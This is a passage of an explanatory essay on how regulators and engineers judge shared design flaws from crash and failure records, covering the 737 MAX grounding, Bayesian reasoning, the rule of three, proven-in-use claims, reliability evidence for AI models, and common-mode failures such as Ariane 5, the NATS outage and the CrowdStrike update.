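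Dickson gave the committee another reason at its December 2019 hearing, saying that the FAA had not really known the root cause of the Lion Air accident. He weakened this reason in later written answers, where he acknowledged that the FAA knew after the accident that a faulty sensor had set off MCAS. The committee's staff treat the two statements as contradictory. Both can be true if "root cause" means the full findings of an investigation, but the FAA already knew enough to decide whether the other aircraft had the same weakness.

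After the crashes Congress ordered an outside review of TARAM. The FAA declined to discuss the MAX analysis with the reviewers, so their findings concern the method and not that particular use of it. Even so, the National Academies identified most of the places where the MAX estimate went wrong:

- The FAA's handbook had no guidance on uncertainty. Analysts could vary one input at a time to see what happened, if they chose to, but nobody had to work out how far the answer might move when several inputs were doubtful at once.
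- The review board that decided on corrective action handled common-cause failures by engineering judgment, with no numbers.
- The method had no apparent way to assess how reliable crews were in the circumstances they would actually face.
- The FAA had one recognised expert in the method and no formal training in it.

Robert Jones, a former FAA safety engineer, told The Columbian how he had estimated, for a different analysis, the chance that pilots would mishandle a certain failure. He asked several FAA pilots, got wildly different answers, and settled on 1 in 100 as a reasonable middle value. Jeff Guzzetti, a former accident investigator who sat on the review committee, said that such estimates "weren't plucked out of the air" but did not rest on quantitative data either. The total of 15.4 crashes is more precise than its inputs justify.

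The reviewers also wanted the FAA's administrator and senior staff to know and understand the results of any analysis with significant consequences. In the MAX case, it is unclear who did. Bahrami told House Transportation Committee staff that he was not familiar with the details, and the committee could not get the FAA to list who else had received them.

### What one crash proves, and what a second adds

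In February 2019 Bahrami and his colleagues described the Lion Air crash to the committee's leaders as a "one-off". Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, can show how much one crash should count.

Suppose that 2 percent of new aircraft types have a hidden flaw that causes one crash per 200,000 flights, while a sound type crashes once per 5 million. A new type then crashes once in its first 200,000 flights. If it has the flaw, the expected number of crashes over that period is 1, and the standard formula for rare events (the Poisson distribution) gives a 36.8 percent chance of seeing exactly one. If it is sound, the expected number is 0.04 and the chance of seeing exactly one is 3.84 percent. The flaw therefore makes the crash about 9.6 times more likely. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by that ratio:

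(0.02 ÷ 0.98) × (0.368 ÷ 0.0384) ≈ 0.195

Odds of 0.195 to 1 mean a probability of about 16 percent that every copy is 25 times as dangerous as it should be. The type is still probably sound, but that is a large risk to accept on behalf of passengers.

If the type crashes a second time by 400,000 flights, the chance of seeing two crashes in that many flights is 27.1 percent with the flaw and 0.295 percent without it. The ratio of the two rises to 92 and the probability of a flaw to about 65 percent, which makes bad luck a much less likely explanation than it was after one crash.

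The result depends heavily on the prior probability of a flaw, which nobody knows. One crash makes a flaw slightly more likely than not if the prior is 10 percent, but leaves the probability below 2 percent if the prior is 0.2 percent. Within days of the Lion Air crash, the FAA knew that one faulty sensor could repeatedly push the nose down, so it had good reason to start from a higher prior than the average for new aircraft types.

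The real MAX had about two catastrophic accidents per million flights when regulators grounded it, according to industry estimates in ProgramBusiness' *FAA Knew Boeing’s 737 MAX Was Risky but Allowed Flights*. Two crashes in a million flights is weaker evidence of a flaw than two in 400,000. If we keep the 2 percent prior and the same standard for a sound type, and assume that a flaw causes one crash per 500,000 flights, the rate that best fits the record, the probability of a flaw is only about 25 percent.

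But crash counts leave out how similar the crashes were. Both MAXs were nearly new, and both crashed minutes after take-off, after the pilots had struggled to keep the nose up. Suppose two unrelated accidents would resemble each other that closely one time in 20, while two accidents caused by the same flaw nearly always would. The resemblance then raises the odds of a flaw about twentyfold, which takes its probability from 25 percent to 87 percent. The one-in-20 figure is invented, but the example shows why officials spent the three days after the second crash arguing about whether the two flights were alike.

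### March 2019: who grounded first

China and Indonesia grounded the MAX on 11 March, the day after the Ethiopian crash. The European Union followed on 12 March and Canada on 13 March, shortly before the FAA. AVweb's *FAA Brass Overruled Engineers On MAX Grounding* calls the United States the last country to ground the plane.

Engineers in the FAA office that oversaw Boeing had recommended grounding the plane sooner, while the investigation continued, because they saw similarities between the two accidents, according to a 2023 report by the US Transportation Department's inspector general. Senior officials waited, and other data suggested that the crashes did not involve the same system, according to Wallace in *FAA headquarters initially overrode its own engineers’ 737 Max grounding recommendation*.

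On 12 March an engineer drafted a new analysis that put the risk to the fleet at more than 13 times the FAA's guideline, and an official noted at the time that this suggested a 25 percent chance of another accident within 60 days, as Sawt Beirut International's *U.S. engineers recommended grounding Boeing 737 MAX soon after second crash* reports. For a fleet of 387, that chance is equivalent to about 40 times the crash rate implied by the December figures. Although the software was the same in both months, the second crash had changed what an engineer could believe about the pilots.

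Whether headquarters "overruled" its engineers depends partly on how the wait is described. AVweb's *DOT's Third FAA Review Suggests 'Lessons Learned' From 737 Max* presents it as a delay to obtain and interpret more detailed data. Better satellite tracking and evidence from the wreckage then strengthened the case that the flights were similar enough for the FAA to act on the afternoon of the 13th. According to HSToday, the inspector general found that the agency had broadly followed its own process, which by design leaves much to engineers' judgment.

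If the 25 percent figure was right, waiting three days to ground the aircraft carried about a 1.4 percent chance of a third crash. An agency that sees itself as data-driven may accept that risk for the sake of certainty. The Chinese and European regulators evidently did not, though they had no better information. They reversed the burden of proof, grounding a new type with two similar-looking crashes in five months until somebody could show that the crashes were unrelated.

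### Four days for the MD-11

The FAA acted much faster in November 2025 than after the Lion Air crash, when it took 135 days and a second crash to order a grounding. A UPS MD-11 freighter crashed after take-off from Louisville on 4 November, when its left engine and pylon tore away. Four days later, the agency grounded every MD-11 pending inspection.

The FAA (2025) stated in the directive that the reason the engine had come off was still under investigation, but that the unsafe condition was "likely to exist or develop" in other aircraft of the same design. Before the end of the month, it extended the order to the DC-10 and MD-10 because their engine-pylon structure was similar in design (FAA, 2025), although none of those aircraft had been in an accident that month.

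The phrase "likely to exist or develop" does not by itself explain why the FAA grounded the MD-11 so quickly. It is the legal test for any airworthiness directive, including the one that only revised the MAX's flight manual in 2018. The FAA believed that a procedure would let MAX pilots cope, but no procedure would let MD-11 pilots keep an engine attached. There was also more direct evidence of a problem with the type, because a crew is unlikely to cause a pylon to separate on take-off, and the fault might have been in a structure that every MD-11 has. Maintenance could still have been the cause, as it was for the DC-10 in 1979, but an inspection before the next flight would guard against that too.

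Two circumstances made the decision easier. First, *MD-11 Fleet Grounded While UPS Probe Continues* (Broderick, 2025) reports that Boeing, which had inherited the type from McDonnell Douglas, recommended the grounding itself, and describes the grounding as giving investigators time while removing the risk of a repeat. Second, the fleets were small and old, with ch-aviation (2025) counting seven active DC-10s in the United States, four of them firefighting tankers. The MAX, by contrast, was Boeing's best-selling aircraft, with thousands still to deliver. Regulators are not supposed to weigh an aircraft's commercial importance when they assess a risk, but it probably affected how much proof they wanted.

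### Getting back into the air

To lift a grounding, a regulator needs to know that the remedy works and that each aircraft has had it. Showing that the remedy works can take hours or years, depending on how well engineers understand the flaw and whether they can go back to a trusted design. Applying the remedy to each aircraft and recording it is mostly paperwork and mechanics' time.

| Type | Remedy | Time on the ground | What each aircraft needed before flying |
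|---|---|---|---|
| Airbus A320 family, 2025 | Earlier software for most, hardware for some | Hours for most | The approved protection installed |
| MD-11, 2025–26 | Inspection and a replacement part | About six months | Inspection and repair by a method the FAA had approved |
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2019–20 | Redesigned software, new wiring, retrained pilots | About 20 months in the US | All the changes, a sensor test and a flight without passengers |

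On 28 November 2025, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation might corrupt data critical to the A320's flight controls. It had learned this by analysing a single recent event, in which nobody died. Airbus asked airlines to take immediate precautionary action, and the European regulator made this mandatory with an emergency directive. The action affected about 6,000 aircraft, more than fifteen times as many as the MAX grounding.

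Most of the grounded aircraft were flying again within hours or days, because the remedy was a rollback to an earlier version of the software. Regulators had already approved that version and it had a service record, so nobody had to prove from scratch that it was safe. A mechanic only had to load it and sign for it. Some aircraft needed new hardware, which took longer.

A rollback requires an earlier version without the flaw, and the MAX did not have one, because MCAS had relied on a single sensor at a time since the type entered service. The nearest equivalent would have been to remove MCAS. A Canadian official suggested in an email to other regulators that it had "to go", though Canada's regulator said this was not necessarily its own view. The FAA replied to the House Transportation Committee that MCAS was there partly so that the aircraft would meet airworthiness requirements. Removing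 it would therefore have eliminated the flaw but reopened the question of whether the aircraft met those requirements.

The difficulty with the MD-11 was finding out what to repair. The directive required an inspection and any resulting corrective work, using an FAA-approved method, before the aircraft could fly again, but investigators had not yet established the cause. Somebody had to work out where to look, what counted as damage and how to fix it, and then persuade the FAA. That took about six months, and the eventual remedy included replacing a part. For an old freighter, whether the work is worthwhile soon matters more than whether the type can be made safe. UPS retired its MD-11s without waiting for the remedy.

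Lifting the MAX grounding took the most evidence, because the FAA had to be satisfied that a new design was safe after approving a bad one. The FAA usually delegates about 94 percent of the analysis and testing in a certification to manufacturers and other outside organisations, but it delegated none of this work for the MAX software.

The FAA's review, published on 18 November 2020, covered several safety issues, each with its own remedy. They include the use of a single sensor, MCAS resetting and issuing repeated commands, its power over the stabiliser, the crews' ability to recognise and respond to a failure, and the missing alert for disagreeing sensors (FAA, 2022). The new software compares both sensors and stops MCAS from acting if they disagree, so one bad sensor can no longer trigger it. MCAS can push the nose down only once for each genuine high reading, and never so far that the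 pilots can't overcome it by pulling back on the column. These last two restrictions limit the damage if the sensor comparison fails.

A technical advisory board, independent of the original certification, checked the work and kept a list of actions to complete. Two of the items in the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) were to make sure that the checklist for a speed trim system failure also covered MCAS, and to add disagreement between the angle-of-attack sensors to the signs of an unreliable airspeed reading. These seemingly small changes mattered because confused pilots had faced several warnings at once in the two crashes.

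Training changed the most. In January 2019, three months after the Lion Air crash, Boeing proposed that pilots moving from the older 737 to the MAX learn about the revised MCAS by reading, the lightest form of training. On 1 March the FAA agreed to evaluate the proposal but warned Boeing that the proposal might not qualify. The simulators were booked for 13 March, the day the MAX was grounded. When the MAX returned to service, pilots had to train in a simulator before flying it, and the FAA had to approve each US airline's training programme separately.

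The directive that released the existing US MAX fleet, issued in 2020 and posted by the FAA (2022), required new software for the flight computers and cockpit displays, revised crew procedures, rerouted wiring for the stabiliser, a test of the angle-of-attack sensors and a readiness flight. It also tightened the rules on which broken equipment an airline may leave unrepaired when it dispatches a MAX. According to the FAA, the agency kept for itself the job of issuing airworthiness certificates for aircraft built during the grounding, so Boeing could not send them straight to customers. Aircraft that had been parked for a year and a half also needed maintenance before they could fly again.

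The FAA's decision to lift the grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX applied only to the aircraft and airspace under its authority, although foreign regulators had taken part in the review. Europe's regulator cleared the MAX in January 2021. China had been the first country to ground it, and airlines there did not resume passenger flights with it until January 2023.

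## How much does a safe record across many copies prove?

Usually the evidence is a growing total of flight hours without a crash. A short calculation from those hours gives an upper limit on the aircraft's failure rate. But the calculation relies on assumptions about the copies and the conditions they have flown in, and a design flaw can easily make those assumptions false.

### The rule of three

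Suppose a machine fails with probability p each time somebody uses it, independently of all the other uses. The chance of n uses without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−pn) when p is small. After a clean run, an engineer can ask how large p could be before that run would count as surprising luck. If the cut-off is a 5 percent chance, then

e^(−pn) = 0.05, so pn ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who have done a procedure more than 30 times without a disastrous complication. A surgeon with 300 operations and no deaths can rule out, with 95 percent confidence, a death rate above about 1 percent (3/300), but not a lower rate. For 99 percent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

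"95 percent confidence" means that if the true rate were above 3/n, a clean run would have occurred less than 5 percent of the time. The chance that the true rate is below 3/n also depends on what the engineer had reason to believe beforehand, so it need not be 95 percent.

The rule works for hours as well as uses. If a copy fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, its chance of lasting t hours is e^(−λt). The chance that several copies all last is the product of their terms, so their hours add up in the exponent. Only the total number of hours matters, so ten copies running for one hour each give as much evidence as one copy running for ten hours.

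A manufacturer may add together the hours of a whole fleet only under certain conditions. The failure rate has to be the same in every copy and stay constant as the copies age. All the hours must come from the same version. The mix of conditions and requests that the copies have met, called the operational profile, has to match the mix they will meet in future. The copies also need separate exposures. If the clocks of 1,000 copies pass midnight on the same New Year's Eve, the fleet has tested that date only once.

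### What a million clean hours rule out

If 1,000 copies have each run for 1,000 hours without a failure, they have run for a million hours in total, and we can be 95 percent confident that the rate of random failures is at most about three per million hours. That limit is about one failure per 333,000 hours, even though no copy has run for more than 1,000. The inference is sound because a constant failure rate does not depend on a copy's age.

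Suppose the copies share a flaw that appears only after 5,000 hours on one copy, much as fatigue took time to crack the Comet's cabin. None of them has run that long. They would have a clean record with or without the flaw, so their million hours are no evidence about it. If 100 copies had instead run for 10,000 hours each, half of the million hours would come after the 5,000-hour mark, and a record with no failures would limit the failure rate after that point to about six per million hours. Anyone relying on a fleet's total hours should therefore also check how long its oldest copies have run.

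A large volume of requests does help expose a flaw triggered by a particular input, but only if that input is already in use. Suppose the trigger appears in one request in 10 million. The chance that it has not yet appeared is e⁻¹, or 37 percent, after 10 million requests, 5 percent after 30 million, and practically zero after a billion. If the trigger is a date that has not arrived, or a kind of document that nobody has yet uploaded, even a trillion clean requests would not expose the flaw.

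### Concorde before and after July 2000

Concorde had carried passengers for 24 years without a fatal accident when one crashed near Paris. In *With One Crash, Concorde Ranks Last in Safety*, Don Phillips of the Washington Post (2000) noted that it had gone statistically from the safest aircraft in the world to the most dangerous. AirDisaster, a website that compiled accident rates, listed one fatal event in about 80,000 Concorde flights, or 12.5 per million. Other modern jets had roughly 1.5 per million, according to *The Concorde's Uncertain Future*.

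Both rankings rested on little evidence. By the rule of three, 80,000 flights without a fatal accident are compatible with a rate as high as 37.5 fatal accidents per million flights, which is 25 times the rate of ordinary jets. A type with the ordinary rate would have no fatal accident in that many flights 89 percent of the time, and a type with a rate of 12.5 per million would have none 37 percent of the time. Concorde's clean record was therefore only 2.4 times as likely if it was as safe as other jets as if it was eight times as dangerous.

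Concorde's single fatal crash did not prove that it was more dangerous than an ordinary jet either. An ordinary jet would have about an 11 percent chance of at least one fatal accident in 80,000 flights, so the crash could have been bad luck. After that accident, the 95 percent range for Concorde's rate ran from about 0.3 to 70 fatal accidents per million flights.

Before Concorde's first fatal crash, its record of tyre failures was much better evidence about its safety than its lack of fatal accidents. Tyrepress' *Concorde "Had History Of Tyre Failures"* reports that French investigators counted 57 burst tyres since 1976, and that at least six earlier blowouts had damaged fuel tanks. That comes to a burst about every 1,400 flights and tank damage about every 13,000. The cases of tank damage were warnings of how a fatal accident could happen.

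### Why testing stops short of one in a billion

The usual target for the most critical systems in an airliner is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this target is less strict than it sounds. For any one such system, it still leaves about a 10 percent chance of at least one catastrophic failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

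By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate takes three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years on one copy. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) sets a stricter target of one failure per billion ten-hour missions. A system that just met it would fail about once every 10 billion hours, so seeing one failure would take an average of 1.14 million years with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. Butler and Finelli thought that budgets would rarely allow more than ten copies. They also assumed that the chance of failure per input stays constant, and noted that the problem is even harder if it does not.

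The method still fails if bugs are found and fixed along the way. Butler and Finelli took data from six experimental programs and extrapolated how they improved as bugs were removed. By this projection, one program would reach the target only after 23 bugs were removed, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years. Common bugs show up early, so those that remain are rare and take longer to find. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command and control system whose average time between failures grew about 3.6-fold during testing, while the total running time grew almost twelvefold. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. One user would probably never encounter such a fault, but a fleet of 10,000 copies running continuously would encounter it about twice a year.

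Littlewood and Strigini then ask what a clean run predicts. For an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, they derive the chance that a system which has run for a time t₀ without failing will last a further time t:

t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the system has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 without one and a 10 percent chance of lasting another 9,000. An observer needs a record of a billion failure-free hours to have even odds of a billion more. To be confident of much more than that, the observer needs grounds other than the record.

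A good development method is one possible source of confidence, but the same kind of arithmetic applies to its record. If a method has produced n successes in n projects, and the observer had no earlier opinion of it, the chance that the next project succeeds is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). After ten successes in ten projects, the chance of failure is about 8 percent. The history of an earlier product helps only if the new one is similar to it, and nobody has a good measure of similarity for software.

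Extremely reliable software can exist, but it is hard to know in advance which systems are that reliable. The Bell telephone switches in the United States reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage on 15 January 1990.

The argument has held up fairly well. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability… – 20 years on*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) stood by their main point but objected to readers who credited them with a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. The limit depends on the system and on the evidence that engineers can collect. Faster computers had by then made very long simulated tests practical, so the doubt was now whether the simulation was realistic and whether the program checking the answers was right. They also disliked that some people cited their work to defend aviation's practice of certifying software by the quality of its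 development, without giving a failure rate.

### The "proven in use" argument

A supplier with thousands of copies in service can argue that customers have already tested the product. IEC 61508, the safety standard that distinguishes random from systematic failures, allows a version of this argument. A component can count as "proven in use" if its previous conditions of use were the same as the new ones or sufficiently close, according to Omron's *Can an E/E/PE safety-related system contain hardware and/or software*. In *Proposed rewrite of IEC 61508 "proven in use" assessment conditions for SW*, Loebl (2013) recalls reviewing such an argument for the US nuclear regulator. A company wanted to use its software in new reactors on the grounds that the software had run for four or five decades without a failure.

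A judgment of "sufficiently close" can be badly wrong. Ladkin's *Assessing Critical SW as "Proven in Use"* (2013) describes a hypothetical supplier of industrial temperature sensors. A hundred units have together logged over half a million hours with no dangerous failure. The target is one failure per 100,000 hours, which requires 300,000 hours under the rule of three, so the record looks ample.

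The supplier then installs the same software, with new supporting chips, in a plant that is regularly very hot. The heat makes the chips report errors more often, sometimes four at once. The memory for logging errors can handle this twice but overflows the third time, which stops the software. This had never happened in the older plants because they shut down whenever they got that hot, and restarting them cleared the memory. The sensor now fails about every two weeks, although conditions in the old and new plants were always within the sensor's specification.

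*Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) lists the stricter conditions Ladkin had in mind. The inputs in future use must have the same distribution as those in the record, not just a similar one. The probability of failure must stay constant. Somebody must have detected every failure, including any that another fault concealed. The surroundings must have no hidden influence.

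Two of their examples show why they are so strict. Some critical software has a maintenance mode in which it stops doing its normal job, and a particular combination of inputs switches that mode on. The supplier's operating history will usually leave the mode out, so a new customer whose equipment occasionally produces the combination will see failures that the history gave no reason to expect. In the other example, a developer assured assessors that a program did not depend on GPS signals. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the program soon stopped working properly. GPS had been available throughout its previous operation, but nobody had thought to record that condition.

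Taken literally, these conditions rule out most real claims. Ladkin and Littlewood themselves cannot see how anyone could show that an operating system will receive exactly the same inputs again. But it would be odd to ignore half a million failure-free hours because the next plant is slightly different. It is more useful to ask how much weight to give those hours alongside everything else engineers know.

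### Conservative Bayesian inference

Bayes' rule can combine a clean record with earlier evidence, such as an inspection of the design. Ordinarily, the assessor must assign a probability to every possible failure rate before the test begins. Few people can justify that much detail, and with no failures in the data, the invented details may largely determine the answer. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, introduced an alternative, now called conservative Bayesian inference. Assessors state only what they can defend, for example "I am 90 percent sure that the system meets its target". The calculation then uses the least favourable prior beliefs that fit this statement.

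*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies the method to self-driving cars. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that they are at least as safe. Strigini (2021) calculates that a test fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 miles an hour would have to drive day and night for 12.5 years to cover that distance.

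Suppose instead that engineers are already 90 percent sure that the car is 100 times safer than a human driver, perhaps because a simple and well-checked safety system backs up the machine learning. The least favourable belief puts the other 10 percent on a car only just worse than a human driver, since that is the dangerous car that clean miles take longest to expose. The odds in the car's favour start at 9 to 1. For 95 percent confidence they have to reach 19 to 1, so the evidence must multiply them by 2.11. Each clean mile multiplies them by e^(p − ε), where p is the human death rate per mile and ε is the target, a hundredth of it. The number of miles needed is therefore

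ln(2.11) ÷ (p − ε) = 0.747 ÷ (1.08 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 69 million

That is a quarter of the original figure. If the engineers are only 10 percent sure that the car meets its target, the same calculation gives 476 million miles, well above the figure from the rule of three. The better the evidence from before the test, the fewer miles the test needs. However long the test, the method can't support a claim that the car is better than its target.

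The result depends heavily on the 90 percent figure, which someone has to justify. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* also objects to deliberately pessimistic figures, arguing that it is "better to be candid than conservative" because such figures can mislead people who use them in later decisions. Zhao and colleagues accept part of this danger. An assumption that is pessimistic for one question may be optimistic for another, so an assessor who reuses the worst case from one calculation in a different one can end up overconfident. For deciding whether to let a fleet operate, a correctly calculated worst case still seems the better guide, because even an honest best guess may have little evidence behind it.

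The same approach gives a sobering view of new aircraft. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, consider a safety claim of one catastrophe per billion flights that assessors are 99 percent sure is correct. If it is wrong, they think the risk is at most one in 1,000. The risk on the next flight is then at most

0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁵

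This is 10,000 times the certified figure, and nearly all of it comes from the 1 percent doubt. Tightening the claim to one in a trillion would make no noticeable difference. The 737 MAX is one of their examples of a claim that turned out to be wrong. In slides from 2025, Strigini suggests that safety analysts also prepare a weaker backup claim that would hold even if the main claim failed.

Early accident-free operation does much more to reduce this kind of doubt than to show that the billion-hour target has been met. Suppose assessors are 80 percent sure that the risk is at most one in 100,000 per flight. About 1,000 flights without an accident would lower the worst-case estimate to one in 10,000. It therefore makes sense to begin with a few copies. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) calculate how much further operation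 the record can support at an accepted level of risk, rather than trying to prove a tiny failure rate for all time. This limits how quickly the fleet can grow, because a larger fleet uses up the allowed operation in fewer days.

### What this means for AI models

Some of Butler and Finelli's 1993 pessimism looks dated when applied to AI, because a million copies of a model running continuously would accumulate their 10 billion hours in about 14 months. A model that answers 100 million requests a day reaches a billion in ten days, and if none of them produced a certain kind of failure, the rule of three would put the rate of that failure at no more than about three per billion requests. No airliner has had that much exposure. But such a record is evidence only about the conditions in which it was collected.

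A single request is often the wrong unit to count as a trial. Ladkin and Littlewood treat everything that a program receives between one reset and the next as a single input. For a chatbot, that would make a whole conversation one trial, and if the chatbot kept a memory between conversations, it would be unclear where one trial ended and the next began. A million short conversations are also poor evidence about an agent that works on one task for days, for the same reason that young aircraft are poor evidence about old ones. Similar tasks are not independent trials either. *AgentS4D* (2026), a safety benchmark for AI agents, derives its test cases from 76 source tasks. It keeps all the cases from one task together when estimating the uncertainty in its results, because a model that fails on one version of a task may well fail on the others.

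Averages over all users can hide a dangerous minority of uses. Suppose a model handled a billion requests without a failure, and 1,000 of them concerned a rare drug interaction. The record rules out an overall failure rate above three per billion, but for that subject it only rules out rates above three per 1,000. For this sort of reason, *CUBICS* (2026), a method for assessing machine learning in safety-related systems, estimates the probability of failure separately for each situation. That requires listing the situations, which is hard for a car and much harder for a general-purpose model whose users keep inventing new ones.

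Developers often replace an AI model within months, and how much of the old record carries over depends on how sure they are that the new version is no worse. Zhao and colleagues worked this out for a self-driving car whose old version had 69 million clean miles, just enough to show that it was as safe as a human driver. If engineers are certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further testing. If they are 99 percent sure, it needs about 19 million clean miles of its own. If they are 80 percent sure, it needs about 170 million, more than the old version did, because the old version's miles cannot remove the doubt about what changed. A popular AI model would build up a new record quickly, but the public would be exposed to the new version in the meantime.

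The calculation for a trigger found in one request in 10 million applies only if people come across it by accident. Someone trying to get past a model's safeguards may send thousands of variations until one works, and then post it online. A trigger that almost never occurred can then become common within a week, with no change to the model. Ladkin and Littlewood raise a similar worry about the maintenance mode, which an insider who knew the right inputs could use to keep a system out of action almost continuously. When people are deliberately searching for triggers, a clean record mainly shows that they have not succeeded yet or have not disclosed it.

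Failures that go unreported may be the hardest to deal with. An aircraft accident is difficult to miss, but a person who believes a wrong answer has no reason to report it. If every failure were reported, a billion requests with no reports would limit the failure rate to about three per billion. If only one failure in 1,000 is reported, the limit is about three per million, so about 3,000 people could have received a bad answer without the developer knowing.

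Even records that include the failures can mislead if they don't say what kind of failure each one was. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study software that decides whether to interrupt a self-driving car's planned manoeuvre. The software can fail by stepping in needlessly or by missing a real danger, but some logs record only that it failed. Salako and Muhammad found that an assessor who has only such logs can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when trying to be cautious. It is also hard to tell which decisions were failures. If the software brakes and nothing happens, someone has to reconstruct what the car would have done otherwise. Classifiers that block dangerous requests to AI models present the same difficulty, because a blocked request leaves no answer from the model to judge.

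## Do all copies fail at once, or one after another?

A shared design flaw is present in every copy from the day it enters service, but a copy fails only when something triggers the flaw. Some triggers reach one copy at a time, so the first failure gives people a chance to protect the rest. Others reach thousands of copies within minutes, before anyone could order a grounding.

### Triggers that reach one copy at a time

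Fatigue causes aircraft of the same design to fail at different times. For example, the two Comets lost in 1954 broke up three months apart. Failures become more frequent as a fleet ages and wears, so the time between the first two accidents is a poor guide to how soon a third will happen.

The trigger for MCAS was a failed sensor, a chance event on one aircraft. The radiation behind the 2025 A320 order is a mixed case, because a solar storm would raise the danger for many aircraft at once, but each would presumably still fail only if a chance hit affected it.

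A fault triggered by a timer can make copies fail all at once or one after another, depending on when each copy's timer started. In 2015 the FAA issued a directive about such a fault in the Boeing 787. Each of its four main generators has a control unit with a software counter that overflowed after 248 days of continuous power, putting the unit into failsafe mode. (A counter that ticks 100 times a second and runs out at 2³¹ lasts 248.55 days, so this one probably worked that way.) If all four units had received power at the same moment, they would all go into failsafe mode at the same moment, and the aircraft would lose all its alternating current, possibly in flight, despite having four generators.

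However, the failures would have been staggered across the fleet. Each 787 counted from its own last power-up, so two aircraft would reach day 248 at the same time only by coincidence. A bug triggered by a calendar date is more dangerous, because every copy with a correct clock reaches that date at the same time, or within about a day if the software uses local time.

Boeing found the 787 fault in laboratory testing. The FAA considered it urgent enough to skip the usual public comment, but it did not ground the aircraft. Instead, it required operators to switch the power off at least once every 120 days. The agency estimated that this would take an hour's work and cost $85 each time. In 2018, a later FAA directive required corrected software instead.

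### One input, given to the backup as well

The first Ariane 5 rocket, launched on 4 June 1996, carried two identical units that measured its orientation and movement, one active and the other running alongside as a backup. About 37 seconds into the flight, both had shut down, the engine nozzles swung to their limits, and the rocket broke up. The full account, the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), reports that the backup failed first, one 72-millisecond data cycle before the active unit. ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996), the space agency's summary of the inquiry, calls the two failures simultaneous.

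In both units, software carried over from Ariane 4 converted a value related to horizontal speed into a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4 had, so the value overflowed. The calculation was useless after lift-off, but it kept running for about 40 seconds because of an Ariane 4 requirement that did not apply to the new rocket. Engineers had found seven variables that could cause this kind of error, but protected only four to limit the computer's workload. They believed that the other three were physically limited or had a large margin of safety, and nobody tested the unit against Ariane 5's trajectory.

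The specification required a unit to shut itself down after any such error. That is sensible if errors come from failing hardware, because the other unit will still work. On this flight both units had working hardware and the same software, so the rule shut both down. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board blamed the programme's habit of preparing only for random hardware failures. It wanted engineers to treat software as faulty until the best available methods showed it was correct.

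On 28 August 2023, British air traffic control lost its main system for processing flight plans and the backup in much the same way. The system had handled more than 15 million plans before it received one for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. CAA's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), which an independent panel wrote for the UK's aviation regulator, describes the failure. The software found where the flight would enter British airspace, then looked for where it would leave. It rejected two candidate exit points because the airline's original plan did not include them. The next candidate was Deauville, in France, whose code is DVL. The original plan contained DVL, but as the code for Devil's Lake, North Dakota.

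The software had therefore calculated that the aircraft left Britain long before it arrived. It stopped to avoid sending corrupt data to controllers. The backup took over, received the same flight plan, made the same mistake and stopped too. The sequence took about 20 seconds. The two systems had separate power supplies, data feeds and equipment rooms, but ran the same software. NATS, which runs the service, had specified that the software must handle duplicate codes, but the supplier missed this when writing it.

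Stopping was much easier to defend for air traffic control than for a rocket in flight. Controllers had up to four hours of stored flight data, aircraft could wait on the ground, and the CAA panel knew of no safety incident that resulted directly from the failure. But staff could enter only about 60 plans an hour by hand, compared with about 800 for the system at busy times. The plan that caused the failure also stayed at the front of the queue, because the system could remove a plan only by finishing it. Each time engineers reconnected the system, the same plan shut it down again. They took more than four hours to ask the manufacturer, which found the answer in about half an hour. The failure affected over 700,000 people, many of them for days, and the panel estimated the likely cost at £75 million to £100 million.

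### One update, sent to everyone

A shared flaw can affect far more copies than a main system and its backup. On 19 July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). These were less than 1 percent of all Windows machines, but many belonged to organisations that run critical services.

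The flaw dated from February, when CrowdStrike released a version of its security program, Falcon, with a new feature for detecting attacks. The feature's definition listed 21 input fields, but the program supplied only 20. Nobody noticed because every test and early update accepted any value in the 21st field, so the program never had to read it. The update of 19 July was the first to require a specific value there, which made the program read past the end of its list and crash Windows. A separate checking tool had passed the update because it also expected 21 fields, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024).

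The four earlier updates to this feature had worked, which was part of CrowdStrike's reason for trusting the next one. The company's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) also explains why so many machines crashed together. CrowdStrike released new versions of the program in stages, starting with its own computers, and let customers stay one or two versions behind. It skipped those stages for updates to the detection rules so that it could respond quickly to new threats.

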